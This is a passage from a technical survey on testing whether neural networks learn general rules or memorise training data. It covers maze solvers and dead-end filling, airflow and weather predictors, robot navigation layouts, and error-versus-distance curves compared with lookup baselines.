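The result also depends on luck in training. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks with recall on 9 by 9 mazes in the standard way. The networks averaged 99.9% on 13 by 13 mazes, with almost no variation between runs. On 31 by 31 mazes they averaged 73.9%, but no network scored near that average. One solved almost every maze and another scored 47.9%. The runs differed only in their random starting point, so a team that trained a single network could have reported either success or failure.

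In their experiments, progressive training raised the average only slightly, to 75.0%, although Bansal and colleagues had reached 97.3% with it on much larger mazes. Part of the reason may be that Bansal and colleagues left out networks that scored below 99% on their training mazes, about one in five of those with recall. Tran and colleagues consistently reached 99.9% at 31 by 31 by changing the training target. They blurred each correct answer slightly and trained a second network to tell the blurred answers from the solver's outputs. They also trained the solver to produce outputs that the second network would classify as blurred answers. A far simpler change, training the solver to be less certain about every pixel, gave 98.2%. The 9 by 9 mazes evidently contain enough information to learn from, so a lack of it does not explain why the standard networks failed at 31 by 31.

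All these mazes and maps were square. However large they are, they could not have exposed an error like that of the area-scaled rule.

### Rooms with different proportions

Wang and Geyer (2026), in *Comparative Study of Canvas- and Coordinate-Based Geometry-Conditioned Neural Networks*, varied a room's length and height separately. The length runs from 3 to 9 metres and the height from 3 to 5, both in half-metre steps, which makes 65 rooms. Their networks predict air speed and temperature in a vertical cross-section of each room. Cool air enters at the top left at 1 metre per second and leaves at the bottom right, and the sun heats windows on both side walls. The correct fields come from a conventional flow simulation, which takes 5 to 10 minutes per room, while the networks take about a tenth of a second.

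In this task, the room's size changes the problem because it changes how the air circulates. In short rooms, the jet reaches the far wall and drives a single circulation through the whole room. Beyond a critical length, which depends on the room's height, the jet sinks before it reaches the far wall, and a second, weaker circulation forms at the far end, where the air stays warm.

Wang and Geyer chose the split by hand after looking at the simulated flows. They used 17 rooms for training, 4 for tuning and 44 for testing, and kept the five rooms at the transition between the two patterns out of training. This makes the test stricter than a random split would, because a random draw of 17 training rooms would leave out all five only about one time in five. But the training set includes the four extreme rooms (3 by 3, 9 by 3, 3 by 5 and 9 by 5 metres), so no test room falls outside the training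 range in length or height. The study tests new combinations of length and height within that range, and a new kind of flow between the two seen in training.

Two encodings were compared using nearly the same network. The canvas encoding draws each room to scale on a grid of 126 by 70 points and marks which points lie inside the room. The coordinate encoding stretches a grid of 96 by 96 points over every room and supplies normalised coordinates.

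| Measure | Canvas | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss at the end | 0.000006 | 0.000002 |
| Speed error in test rooms (95% of errors are smaller) | 0.10 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Temperature error in test rooms (95% of errors are smaller) | 0.58 °C | 0.78 °C |

The encoding with the lower training error has the higher test error. Much of this reversal comes from the transitional rooms, where the coordinate network's speed errors reached 0.25 to 0.37 metres per second by the same measure, about three times the canvas network's. It also predicted the wrong flow pattern in three of the five rooms. In a room 7 metres long and 4.5 high, the simulated jet sinks well before the far wall. The canvas network predicted this, but the coordinate network predicted that the jet would reach the wall, as it does in a shorter room. An architect who relied on that prediction would expect cool air in a part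 of the room that stays warm.

In short rooms, the coordinate network was often the better of the two. Wang and Geyer suggest that coordinates are enough for simple flows, but resolution may also play a part. A 4-by-3-metre room covers only 56 by 42 points of the canvas, about a quarter as many as the stretched grid gives it. The comparison also uses only one split and, it seems, one training run per encoding, which is weak evidence for a general ranking given the maze results.

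In the concrete study, Fourel and colleagues varied the aspect ratio of the stones inside a concrete block and kept the block itself a cube. The stones were either about as long as they were wide or one and a half times as long, and they filled either 20% or 40% of the volume. Four networks each trained on one combination of shape and amount until their average error fell to 1% of the strain applied to the block. Networks trained with 20% stone had errors of 3.07% to 4.43% on blocks with 40%, while networks trained with 40% stayed below 1.5% on blocks with 20%. A fifth network, trained on all four combinations, stayed below 1% on each, though it also had four times as many training blocks.

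The amount of stone seems to have mattered more than its shape, since changing the amount altered the networks' internal responses far more. The direction of the change also matters for test design, because a network may pass when the environment becomes simpler and fail when it becomes more crowded. The same may be true of size. Bansal and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on strings of 32 bits generally handled strings of 24 bits, and in fewer repetitions. It is still unknown whether the concrete networks would work on larger blocks, and tests with stretched stones don't show whether they would work on stretched blocks.

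### Why a score can fall when the rule is right

A larger environment can lower a network's score for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Researchers can remedy most of these problems, but they need to plan for them before the test.

The simplest problem is that the network runs for too few repetitions. The usual remedy is to let it run until its output stops changing and to report accuracy at every repetition. Reporting only the peak accuracy is risky because it uses the test answers to decide when to stop. Tran and colleagues found almost no difference between peak and final accuracy for the standard networks on 31 by 31 mazes. On chess puzzles, however, similar networks peaked at 80.8% and had fallen to 0.9% by the fiftieth repetition. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the answer in which the network was most confident, which doesn't require knowing the solution.

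A network may also fail because its *receptive field*, the part of the input that can influence a given output, is too small. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) calculate that the field covers a whole 9 by 9 maze after eight 3 by 3 convolutions and a 13 by 13 maze after twelve. A shallower network may lack the information it needs, whatever it has learned. But covering the maze is not enough. When they trained and tested networks on mazes of the same size, accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers, perhaps because a path winds and is much longer than the maze is wide.

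*Dilated* filters can separate the effect of reach from that of computation, because they skip pixels and so reach further with the same number of layers and parameters. On the 13 by 13 test, dilation raised the score of 36-layer recurrent networks from 23.0% to 50.5% and that of feed-forward networks from 17.7% to 26.5%. Limited reach therefore explains a good part of the original failures, but not the difference between the two kinds of network, since networks of equal depth reach equally far.

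Edges cause problems because a filter at the border of an image needs values from beyond it, and most networks fill these in with zeros. The network can use the zeros as a landmark, but in a larger environment some cells are at unfamiliar distances from them. Wang and Geyer suspect a related effect in their canvas network, whose temperature errors were largest near the right-hand window, where the room meets the empty canvas at a boundary whose position varies between rooms. Fourel and colleagues could avoid edges completely because their concrete blocks repeat periodically, so a filter that leaves one face re-enters at the opposite one. Where that is impossible, researchers can score the cells near the edge separately from the interior.

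A fixed time limit can make a large maze impossible for an agent to finish. In the maze game with five objects, an attempt ended after 200 steps, which is plenty in a 9 by 9 room but could be too few in a maze ten times as wide. Nardelli and colleagues set the limit at roughly three times the length of the shortest path, so it grew with the task. They also kept obstacles at 30% of the area, because changing both size and crowding would test two things at once.

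Rewards can also shrink as mazes grow. In the same study, reaching the goal earned 1 point and each straight step deducted 0.01, so even a perfect agent earns about 0.8 when the goal is 20 steps away and about 0.2 when it is 80 steps away. Researchers can scale the step penalty to the size of the maze, or divide the agent's reward by the best possible reward. Comparable scores matter for benchmarks such as Labyrinth, which *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) introduces for agents that learn by copying demonstrations. Its mazes have adjustable structure and share a reward function so that agents can be compared. The common methods tested on it did poorly in unseen mazes, even when the mix of moves they needed was the same as in training.

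A score that counts only perfect answers falls as mazes get larger, even if the network's accuracy per pixel stays the same, because there are more pixels to get wrong. Bansal and colleagues report that their network solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 by 201, each drawn as a picture of 166,464 pixels. If pixel errors are independent, that success rate corresponds to about one wrong pixel in 550,000. At that rate, the network should solve about 97% of 59 by 59 mazes, which have about 15,000 pixels, and this is what they measured. The same calculation predicts that about 22 of the 100 larger mazes would have exactly one wrong pixel, and 20 did. The fall from 97% to 74% is therefore what we would expect if the network were just as accurate per pixel on the larger mazes.

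Scoring by pixel alone would make the network look better than it is, because most pixels lie off the path and a blank answer gets them right. Reporting both the pixel score and the rate of perfect answers, along with the perfect-answer rate expected if the error rate per pixel stayed constant, shows whether the network has become less reliable or just has more chances to make a mistake.

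## The case for changing the obstacle layout

Obstacles can distinguish the two toy predictors, the count x + y and the true shortest-path search, where size and shape could not. When a wall forces a detour, the shortest path gets longer, but x + y stays the same.

In a 10 by 10 room, a size that occurs in training, a wall at x = 5 from y = 0 to y = 8 leaves a gap only at (5,9). The shortest route from cell (9,0) then goes nine steps up to the row with the gap, nine along it and nine down to the door, for a total of 27. The search returns this distance, but the count x + y and the area-scaled rule both still give 9.

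The count x + y is wrong in 36 of the 91 free cells, all of them behind the wall. A score for the whole room would be about 60%, which could be mistaken for a half-learned rule, although the count does not account for walls at all. An agent's route also reveals the mistake, unlike in the oblong room. An agent that follows x + y from (9,0) walks three steps to (6,0) and stops, because the wall blocks the only neighbouring cell with a lower number.

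### Moving obstacles, adding obstacles and changing the connections

Not every new layout is a good test. Some only move the existing obstacles. If the wall moves from x = 5 to x = 3, the correct answer for cell (4,0) rises from 4 to 22, but the answers for cells that were already behind the wall stay the same. If the gap moves to the bottom of the wall, x + y is again the correct answer for every free cell. Most generators place obstacles at random, so a test on layouts from the same generator already covers changes in obstacle position.

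Raising the density of obstacles may not change any answers. Suppose the room contains only single blocks, no two blocks touch, even at a corner, and none stands against either of the two outer walls that meet at the door. Then every free cell has at least one open step towards the door, so x + y stays exact however many blocks there are.

Other changes affect *connectivity*, meaning which places have a route between them and how many routes there are. Opening a second gap in the wall at (5,4) alters one cell in a hundred, but it cuts the shortest route from (9,0) from 27 steps to 17. It also creates a loop, since a person can go out through one gap and back through the other. The network now has to work out which route to the door is shorter, whereas finding any route was enough when there was only one.

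Before anyone runs the network, an exact solver can show how many correct answers a planned layout change would alter. If the change alters hardly any, a good score on the new layout is weak evidence that the network has learned the mapping.

### Two maze solvers and three kinds of new maze

The best maze solver from Bansal and colleagues had passed the hardest size test, which made it a natural subject for a layout test. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested this solver, which they call DT-Net, and one that Anil and colleagues had built in 2022, which they call PI-Net. Both are recurrent networks with about 780,000 parameters. DT-Net runs for as many repetitions as the researcher chooses, while PI-Net uses a numerical method to look for a state that another repetition would leave unchanged.

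Both networks had trained on the 9 by 9 mazes that Schwarzschild and colleagues used. These mazes had no loops, so exactly one route joined any two points, and the start was always a dead end, with a single open neighbour. The earlier tests of maze size had kept both properties. Knutson and colleagues used a generator that could change each property separately, and counted an answer as correct if it was a valid path of the shortest possible length.

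| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9, as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Larger, up to 99 by 99 | 1.00 at every size, given 3,000 repetitions | close to 1.00 at smaller sizes, lower beyond 59 by 59 |
| 9 by 9, start anywhere | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 9 by 9, with loops | falls sharply | falls almost identically |

The size test used 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, and DT-Net solved all of them. PI-Net's result depended heavily on a setting that limits how much its numerical method stores while searching. With this set to 40, apparently the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49 by 49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised it to 1,000, and the scores in the table use that value.

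DT-Net failed on 28% of mazes when the start could be anywhere, even though the mazes were otherwise of the same kind, with the same walls and a single route. Some of the new starts were still dead ends, so the failure rate for the other starts must have been higher than 28%. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of open cells around the start increased. Some answers lacked large parts of the path, but many mistakes were in the start cell or right next to it. The share of failures hardly changed with the size of the maze.

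A possible explanation is that every training maze began at a dead end, so the single open cell next to the start was always on the correct path. A network could rely on this without learning to choose between two ways out. Testing on larger mazes could not reveal this reliance if they also began at a dead end.

Knutson and colleagues created loops by removing each inner wall with a set probability. Accuracy dropped quickly once this probability rose above zero. Running DT-Net for more than 30 repetitions made no difference, whereas extra repetitions had turned failures into successes in the size test.

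### Dead-end filling

When DT-Net failed on a maze with loops, its output usually contained the correct route with the loops still attached. This is characteristic of *dead-end filling*, a simple method for solving mazes:

1. Mark every open cell as part of the path.
2. Find each marked cell, other than the start and the goal, that has only one marked neighbour, and remove its mark.
3. Repeat step 2 until no such cell remains.

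Each repetition shortens every dead-end branch by one cell. In a maze without loops, the branches eventually disappear and only the route from start to goal remains. The method doesn't require the goal's location or distance, because each cell's update depends only on its neighbours. It works in mazes of any size, but larger mazes need more repetitions because their branches are longer.

Every cell in a loop has two marked neighbours, so the method never removes it. The method also keeps the corridor that connects a loop to the route. A single loop anywhere in the maze therefore makes the answer wrong, and further repetitions cannot fix it.

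This lets us estimate how quickly accuracy should fall. A 9 by 9 maze picture represents a 5 by 5 grid of cells with passages between them, which leaves 16 inner walls that the generator could remove. If it removes each with probability p, the chance that the maze has no loop is (1 − p)^16. At p = 0.1 that is about 19%, so dead-end filling would fail on about four mazes in five.

Knutson and colleagues wrote a program for dead-end filling and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops. The two matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including those where dead-end filling gives a wrong answer. These shared wrong answers are the important evidence, because any correct solver would match on loop-free mazes. Mazes with many loops are less informative, since there is little to fill in and the output is close to a copy of the open cells. Even so, a network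 with a different method seems unlikely to make the same mistakes so consistently.

PI-Net rarely matched the program exactly. Its answers often looked like those of dead-end filling with some stretches missing, and Knutson and colleagues conclude that it learned a rougher version of the same method.

A model needs very few parameters to learn dead-end filling. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a model with 18 adjustable parameters on 1,000 solved 30-by-30 mazes without loops, which took 0.13 seconds. The model starts with every open cell switched on and switches off dead-end cells one at a time. It solved all 1,000 loop-free test mazes but none of the 1,000 mazes in Maze-Hard, which are the same size but have loops. To choose between the two sides of a loop, a solver has to compare distances to the goal,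 and this model had nowhere to store them. With an added layer whose values fall with each step away from the goal, the model had 29 parameters and solved 999 of the Maze-Hard mazes.

Dead-end filling is a real counterpart to x + y in the toy problem. It is exact for every environment the training generator can produce and for larger ones of the same kind, but it fails once the connections change. It isn't memorisation, since it correctly solves mazes a hundred times larger than any in training, but a network that uses it has not learned to find shortest paths.

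### Training on a few loops

An obvious remedy is to include loops in the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net and IT-Net, a simpler relative of PI-Net, on 9 by 9 mazes and varied the probability of removing a wall. They then tested each network on 1,000 mazes for each combination of size and wall-removal probability.

Raising the probability in training from 0 to 0.01 greatly improved accuracy averaged over all test mazes, especially for DT-Net. In *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes* (2025), Knutson interprets this jump as a sign that the network switched to a different method. However, with 16 removable walls per maze, about 15% of the training mazes (roughly 13,000 of 90,000) would contain at least one loop, so the training set changed more than 0.01 suggests. Some improvement was also to be expected because most of the test mazes had loops.

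As the share of loops in training rose, overall accuracy increased, but the networks became worse at larger mazes. The version of DT-Net trained without loops solved large loop-free mazes perfectly. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the new networks' successes, except that accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

Part of the drop on larger mazes may come from a change in connectivity, because a fixed wall-removal probability produces more loops as the maze grows. At a probability of 0.01, a 9 by 9 maze has a 15% chance of containing a loop. A 49 by 49 maze has 576 removable walls, so it gets almost six extra openings on average and nearly always contains a loop. To measure the effect of size alone, researchers would need to keep the number of loops along a typical route roughly constant.

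The new task is also harder to learn. Dead-end filling needs only a local check, but choosing between routes requires distances that stay accurate across the whole maze. Small mazes contain only short distances, so a rough comparison that works there may fail over longer ones. This would explain the loss, but nobody has identified the method the retrained networks use.

### Why the answer is only "partially"

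Knutson and colleagues tested whether such networks learn an algorithm, which they define as a correct and interpretable procedure that scales to harder problems. Their answer is "partially". When the start is a dead end, DT-Net matches dead-end filling almost perfectly on mazes with and without loops. Dead-end filling works from any start in a loop-free maze, but DT-Net often fails when the start has several open neighbours. They also trained many other networks and found no clear evidence that any of them had learned an algorithm.

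Another mismatch is that dead-end filling only removes cells, so it could not restore the missing parts of the route if someone replaced its half-finished work with that from a different maze. Bansal and colleagues made a similar swap with the internal state of networks of this type, and the networks still solved the original maze. DT-Net is therefore probably not carrying out the three steps literally, even where its final answers are the same.

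The match is also between outputs, which is why Knutson and colleagues say that DT-Net *emulates* the algorithm. They cite earlier evidence that the intermediate steps match too, but did not test this themselves.

They examined whether the networks' internal states settle down, since earlier researchers had used this to explain the success of such solvers. They ran each network for 3,400 repetitions and analysed the last 400 states. PI-Net always settled on a single state. DT-Net did so on only 15 of 100 mazes at 9 by 9 and on none of the larger ones. It usually alternated between two states, yet its answers were correct. PI-Net settled on every 69 by 69 maze and still got some of them wrong. Whether a network settles is therefore poor evidence about whether it has learned the right method. A program that waits for DT-Net's internal state to stop changing might also wait forever, so researchers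 should monitor the output instead.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data, and they connect the failures with research on systems that learn a wrong goal that happens to fit their training. The dead-end-filling result supports this idea, and the 18-parameter model shows how simple dead-end filling is. The failures at new starts fit the idea less well, because exact dead-end filling would not have produced them.

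### Testing at other densities

The maze experiments changed the connections while leaving most walls in place. Zhao, Alver and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, changed the density of obstacles instead. Their agents cross a 12 by 12 grid to a goal, and stepping on lava ends the attempt. In training, each cell contained lava with probability 0.4. The tests used new grids with densities of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. That is roughly 36 lava cells in the sparsest grids and 79 in the densest, compared with 58 in training. Every grid had at least one safe path to the goal.

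The main agent, Skipper, plans a route through a small set of intermediate points and attends only to the relevant part of the grid on each stretch. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a baseline agent that shares much of its network but does no planning. With 50 training grids, the baseline did well on those grids but badly at all four test densities. They think it probably relied on memorisation. Skipper did significantly better at every density. They trained each agent 20 times, though they calculated that two runs each would have been enough to detect a difference this large.

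The poor test scores could have come from the new grids or from their new density. None of the four tests used new grids at the training density of 0.4, which would have separated the two causes. Zhao and colleagues also trained the agents on a new grid in every attempt, still at density 0.4. The baseline then did about as well as the simpler version of Skipper at all four densities. A stronger version, which redraws its plan along the way, clearly beat the baseline only at 0.55. The baseline's failure after 50 grids therefore came mostly from having too few training grids rather than from the change in density.

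In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) explains that the training density now lies in the middle of the test range, so the tests include both easier and harder grids. He adds that an endless supply of new training environments is generally unrealistic outside a simulator. The comparison at 50 grids may therefore be more relevant to someone choosing an agent, though it is less informative about the effect of density.

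Raising the obstacle density also makes the open cells less connected. In a very large random grid, the open cells stop connecting one side to the other once about 41% of cells are blocked. The training density is just below that point. A small grid has no such sharp limit, but an agent probably has many routes at a density of 0.25 and few at 0.55, where a route may exist only because the generator guarantees one. This could be why the difference between the stronger Skipper and the baseline remained at 0.55.

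### Replacing one kind of layout with another

Users often face a larger change, such as moving a robot from an open hall to a building full of corridors. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots that sense obstacles with a laser scanner. They generated four kinds of layout: scattered obstacles, mazes that could include some loops, networks of irregular passages, and layouts assembled from tiles, such as warehouses and caverns. Four robots each trained on one kind, and a fifth trained on all four. The table shows how often each robot reached its goal on 1,000 test maps of each kind, averaged over three training runs.

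| Training layouts | Scattered | Mazes | Passages | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| Tiles | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

A robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time among scattered obstacles succeeds only 3.3% of the time in mazes, usually failing by crashing. Testing it only on new maps from the generator used in training would have missed this. The robot probably hadn't memorised routes, because the training maps changed every million steps and it did well on unseen maps of the same kind. More plausibly, it learned to head for the goal and steer round whatever was in the way, which works among scattered obstacles. Mazes are hard for these robots anyway, so the 3.3% should be compared with the 75.1% achieved by the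 robot trained on mazes.

The direction of the change matters a lot, as it did for the concrete blocks with different amounts of stone. The robot trained in mazes still reached 84.6% among scattered obstacles. But training on a difficult layout does not prepare a robot for every layout. On the tile layouts, the maze-trained robot did worse than the one trained only among scattered obstacles, and it often ran out of time.

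The robot trained on all four kinds did about as well on each as the specialist for that kind, although each kind made up only a quarter of its training. This result looks more encouraging than the maze solvers' loss of accuracy after training with loops. However, Jestel and colleagues used the same range of room sizes throughout, so their experiment could not have revealed a similar loss in larger rooms.

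Some networks perform almost as well when the layout changes. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a maze solver in which each cell repeatedly updates itself from its neighbours. The solver was trained on 30 by 30 mazes, apparently those of Maze-Hard, then tested on 1,000 mazes of the same size from a different generator, with a different wall density and different corridor shapes. It found a valid path in all of them and a shortest path in 99.4%. This is good evidence that it did not depend on the look of its training mazes. But the new generator used a method that normally produces mazes without loops, while Maze-Hard has many loops. If the new mazes had none, the change removed a difficulty, and training on mazes without loops and testing on Maze-Hard would have been a harder test.

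Loops also make scoring harder, because a maze can then have several shortest paths. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that Maze-Hard supplies only one reference path per maze, even when others are equally short. Hoover and colleagues found at least 512 shortest paths in every Maze-Hard maze they used for development. The reference path depends on the order in which the exact solver tries the four directions. A network that found a different shortest path would be marked wrong, and one that learned the solver's order would gain an advantage unrelated to planning. Checking that the path is valid and as short as possible, as Knutson and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

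## The case for measuring error against distance from the training data

Each test so far scores a network on one group of environments, and someone then has to decide whether that score is a pass. The verdict depends heavily on the group. For example, the maze solvers from Bansal and colleagues did well at 33 by 33 and failed at 59 by 59. Two networks can also fail the same test even though one breaks down just outside the training range and the other much further out.

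Some researchers treat the whole curve of error against distance from training as the result. *Distance from training* is how far a test environment lies from the nearest training environments, under a stated measure. Users can read from the curve how far from the training environments they can go before the error exceeds what they can accept, so the same test works for users with different tolerances.

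### Ways to measure distance

The simplest measure of distance is the difference in a generator setting. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested their agents on lava grids with densities 0.05 and 0.15 above and below the training density. This measure takes no computation, but it gives all grids of the same density the same distance. It also ignores direction. In Fourel and colleagues' study of concrete, networks made much larger errors when the amount of stone rose than when it fell by the same amount. Researchers should plot the two directions as separate curves.

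The *edit distance* between two layouts is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. For two rooms of the same size, that is the number of cells that are wall in one and free in the other.

A third measure is the mean distance from the test environment to its k nearest training environments, under edit distance or some other measure. With k = 1, this is the distance to the training environment that a lookup baseline would return. A larger k prevents a single odd training environment from making a test environment look familiar.

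These numbers have no natural scale. If two wing sections differ by an average of 0.01 in their coordinates, it isn't obvious whether that is a lot. Lei and colleagues, the group at Tsinghua University who predict airflow around wing sections, solve this by comparing the distance with the gaps inside the training set:

1. For each training shape, average the distances to its five nearest neighbours among the other training shapes. The shape itself has to be left out, because its distance to itself is zero.
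2. Find the 99th percentile of these averages, the value that 99% of the training shapes stay below.
3. For a test shape, average the distances to the five nearest training shapes and divide by that percentile.

The result is called d5*:

d5*(test shape) = (mean distance to its 5 nearest training shapes) / (99th percentile of the same quantity within the training set).

A test shape with d5* = 1 is about as isolated as the most isolated 1% of training shapes. Since one training shape in a hundred lies beyond 1 by definition, there is no reason for a network to fail exactly there. The value also depends on how densely the training shapes are packed. Adding five slightly altered copies of every training shape would shrink the percentile to almost nothing and make every test shape appear much further away, without changing the task.

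### Wing sections far from the training data

Lei and colleagues measured distance from 27,117 training shapes, all of a type designed for flight near the speed of sound. Their 3,405 test shapes came from a program that searches for better wing sections, and included many of the intermediate designs it tried. Of the test shapes, 99.6% lay beyond d5* = 1. The median d5* was 0.24 for the training shapes and 6.90 for the test shapes.

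The test shapes also varied in different ways from the training shapes. Three patterns accounted for 92.7% of the variation among the training shapes but only 27.2% among the test shapes. A random split of the training data could not have produced such a test, but an engineer using the network to search for new designs will routinely encounter shapes like these.

The researchers started from a standard wing section, RAE2822, and changed it in steps into an ellipse a quarter as thick as it is long. The network's predictions became less accurate with each step. At the ellipse, the typical pressure error was almost 3% of the pressure in the undisturbed air. The published results cover only four shapes, at a single speed and angle, so they show that error grows but not whether its rate of growth changes sharply at some point.

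### Predicting the error from the distance

A weather study has enough points to fit a curve. Marey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is more*, trained a network to turn coarse weather maps of the Montreal–Ottawa region, with one value every 32 kilometres, into maps with one value per kilometre. They trained it on many different selections from eight months and tested each version on months it had not seen, which gave 112 results. Their distance is the gap between the average temperature and humidity of the test month and those of the training data, in units of the training data's standard deviation. The temperature error, in degrees, was close to a straight line:

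error = 0.83 + 2.95 · distance.

Distance explained 90% of the variation in error, while the number of training months explained only 7%. A network trained on one July had an error of 26.7 degrees in January. Adding a second July lowered it only to 26.6, but adding two Mays to the two Julys lowered it to 14.3. An average score for "unseen months" would have hidden this by mixing months close to the training data with months far from it.

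When Marey and colleagues left out one month, refitted the line and predicted that month's errors, the fit was almost as good. But eight months are a small sample, however many networks share them, and the line is less accurate than one might expect from the 90% figure. The results for their three example cases are as follows.

| Distance | Error from the line | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.2 degrees | 2.8 degrees |
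| 4.7 | 14.7 degrees | 13.0 degrees |
| 11.0 | 33.3 degrees | 29.1 degrees |

In the case closest to the training data, the real error is more than twice the predicted error, and people are most likely to use the network at short distances.

*GeoQ* (Nguyen, Serino and colleagues, 2026) goes further and estimates the error for each new case. The method takes the network's known error at the nearest training case, or the average over several, and adds a correction. To learn the correction, the researchers remove one cluster of training cases, train a temporary network on the rest and record how much its error on the removed cluster exceeds its error on the nearest remaining cases. After repeating this for every cluster, they train a second network to predict the excess from the direction and distance of the new case. They aim for an estimate that is higher than the true error in 95% of cases.

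In a simple test, a network was trained on the middle half of a wavy curve and tested on the whole curve. The true error stayed below the estimate at 80.4% of the points, well short of 95%. GeoQ also flags cases whose position relative to the training data is unlike any in its own practice cases. At the 58% of points it did not flag, the true error always stayed below the estimate. On ten-day weather forecasts, the error stayed below the estimate 90.2% of the time.

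GeoQ estimates how large an error will be regardless of its cause, and researchers can apply it to any predictor, including a table of stored answers. To infer anything about memorisation from an error curve, they need a further argument about the curve's shape.

### Whether a sudden fall shows memorisation

One argument is that performance drops abruptly on memorised content and gradually on learned content. A stored answer fits only its own case, so a small change to the input should make it wrong, whereas a learned rule should still be roughly right for similar inputs. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, illustrate this with GPT-4o, which they asked to complete a Shakespeare poem and a BBC text too recent to be in its training data. As they corrupted more of the input, performance dropped suddenly on the poem but declined steadily on the BBC text.

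Djiré and colleagues then applied the idea to eight language models that write and analyse computer code, using 19 sets of test problems. They altered each problem at five increasing levels, by rephrasing the instructions or renaming variables, and defined a model's sensitivity as its largest drop in performance from one level to the next. One model, StarCoder, had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on the APPS set, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most sets of this type. They take this as a sign that StarCoder may have memorised APPS. On CVEFixes, a set of security flaws that other researchers suspected had leaked into training data, every model's sensitivity was below 0.1.

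Djiré and colleagues caution that a model may be sensitive because it never learned enough about the subject, rather than because it memorised the problem. They add that a model that sees a problem many times in training may learn to tolerate changes to it while still retrieving a stored answer, which could explain the low values on CVEFixes. They also did not know what the models had trained on, so they could not check any of their conclusions about memorisation.

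The maze results are also hard to reconcile with the claim. Agents that had memorised their training mazes handled small disturbances easily, whereas dead-end filling, which is a rule, gives the wrong answer if the maze contains even one loop.

Averaging can also hide abrupt failures. If a network has memorised a hundred mazes and each stored answer stops working at a different distance, the average score falls in a hundred small steps and looks gradual.

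### Why a table of stored answers can fail gradually

There is a more general objection, which needs only a short derivation. Let F be the true mapping, and suppose that the correct answer changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two environments a and b:

|F(a) − F(b)| ≤ L · distance(a, b).

For a new environment x whose nearest training environment is a, a lookup baseline returns F(a). Its error is therefore

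|F(x) − F(a)| ≤ L · distance(x, a).

The baseline has learned nothing, yet its error can grow no faster than in proportion to the distance.

Nguyen and colleagues prove a similar bound for predictors in general. The error in a new case is at most the error in a known case plus the distance between them times the sum of L, the maximum rate at which the true answer can change, and the maximum rate at which the predictor's output can change. For a table, the known error is zero and the output stays constant around each stored case, so the bound is L times the distance. If a network's output changes smoothly, its error can also grow only gradually with distance, whether or not it has memorised its training cases.

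For example, suppose the table holds the answers for an empty 10 by 10 toy room with the door at (0,0), and the test moves the door along the wall to (k,0). Moving the door by one cell changes the number of steps from any cell by at most one, so L is 1.

| Door moved by | Limit on the table's error | Table's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 1 step | 1.0 steps |
| 2 cells | 2 steps | 1.8 steps |
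| 3 cells | 3 steps | 2.6 steps |
| 4 cells | 4 steps | 3.2 steps |
| 5 cells | 5 steps | 3.8 steps |

This is the kind of gradual decline that is supposed to indicate learning. Whether a failure looks gradual or abrupt can also depend on how researchers score it. If a room counts as correct only when every cell is right, the same table's score falls from 100% to zero as soon as the door moves by one cell.

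### Comparing the network with a lookup baseline

Since a table can produce a gradual curve, the network's curve has to be compared with that of a lookup baseline on the same environments. The useful quantity is the margin at each distance:

margin(distance) = error of the lookup baseline − error of the network.

Researchers can group the test environments by distance and calculate the network's error and the table's error within each group. If the margin between them stays near zero, the network may be doing no more than the table. If the table's error rises with distance while the network's stays low, stored answers from the nearest cases cannot explain the network's success. In the door example, a true shortest-path search makes no errors, so its margin equals the table's average error and grows from 1.0 to 3.8 steps.

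Comparing the network with the baseline at equal distance from the training data also guards against easy tests. Some changes look large but hardly alter the right answer. The baseline also does well on these, so the network's margin over it stays small.

Lei and colleagues made a related comparison using solving time instead of error. They used the network's predicted airflow as a starting point for an exact solver, which finishes sooner if it starts closer to the correct answer. On 200 test cases, the solver typically took 10.10 seconds when it started from a uniform flow, 9.22 seconds from the stored flow of the nearest training case, and 1.76 seconds from the network's prediction. A network trained on about 1,000 cases, 1% of the full set, reduced the time to 2.90 seconds.

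This is good evidence that the network did more than retrieve the nearest stored flow, particularly since nearly all the test shapes were far from the training data. Separate times for each distance would be more informative. A stored flow has to match in speed and angle as well as shape, which makes the baseline weaker. In pilot tests on three-dimensional wings, the solver reached an answer less often when it started from a stored flow than from a uniform one.

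The margin can also change sign. Marey and colleagues compared their weather network with plain interpolation, which fills in the fine map by blending the nearest values on the coarse one and needs no training. The network was better up to a distance of about 0.8 and worse beyond it. This comparison shows where a user would be better off without the network, but it provides little evidence about memorisation because interpolation is not a lookup baseline.

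### When the distance measure misleads

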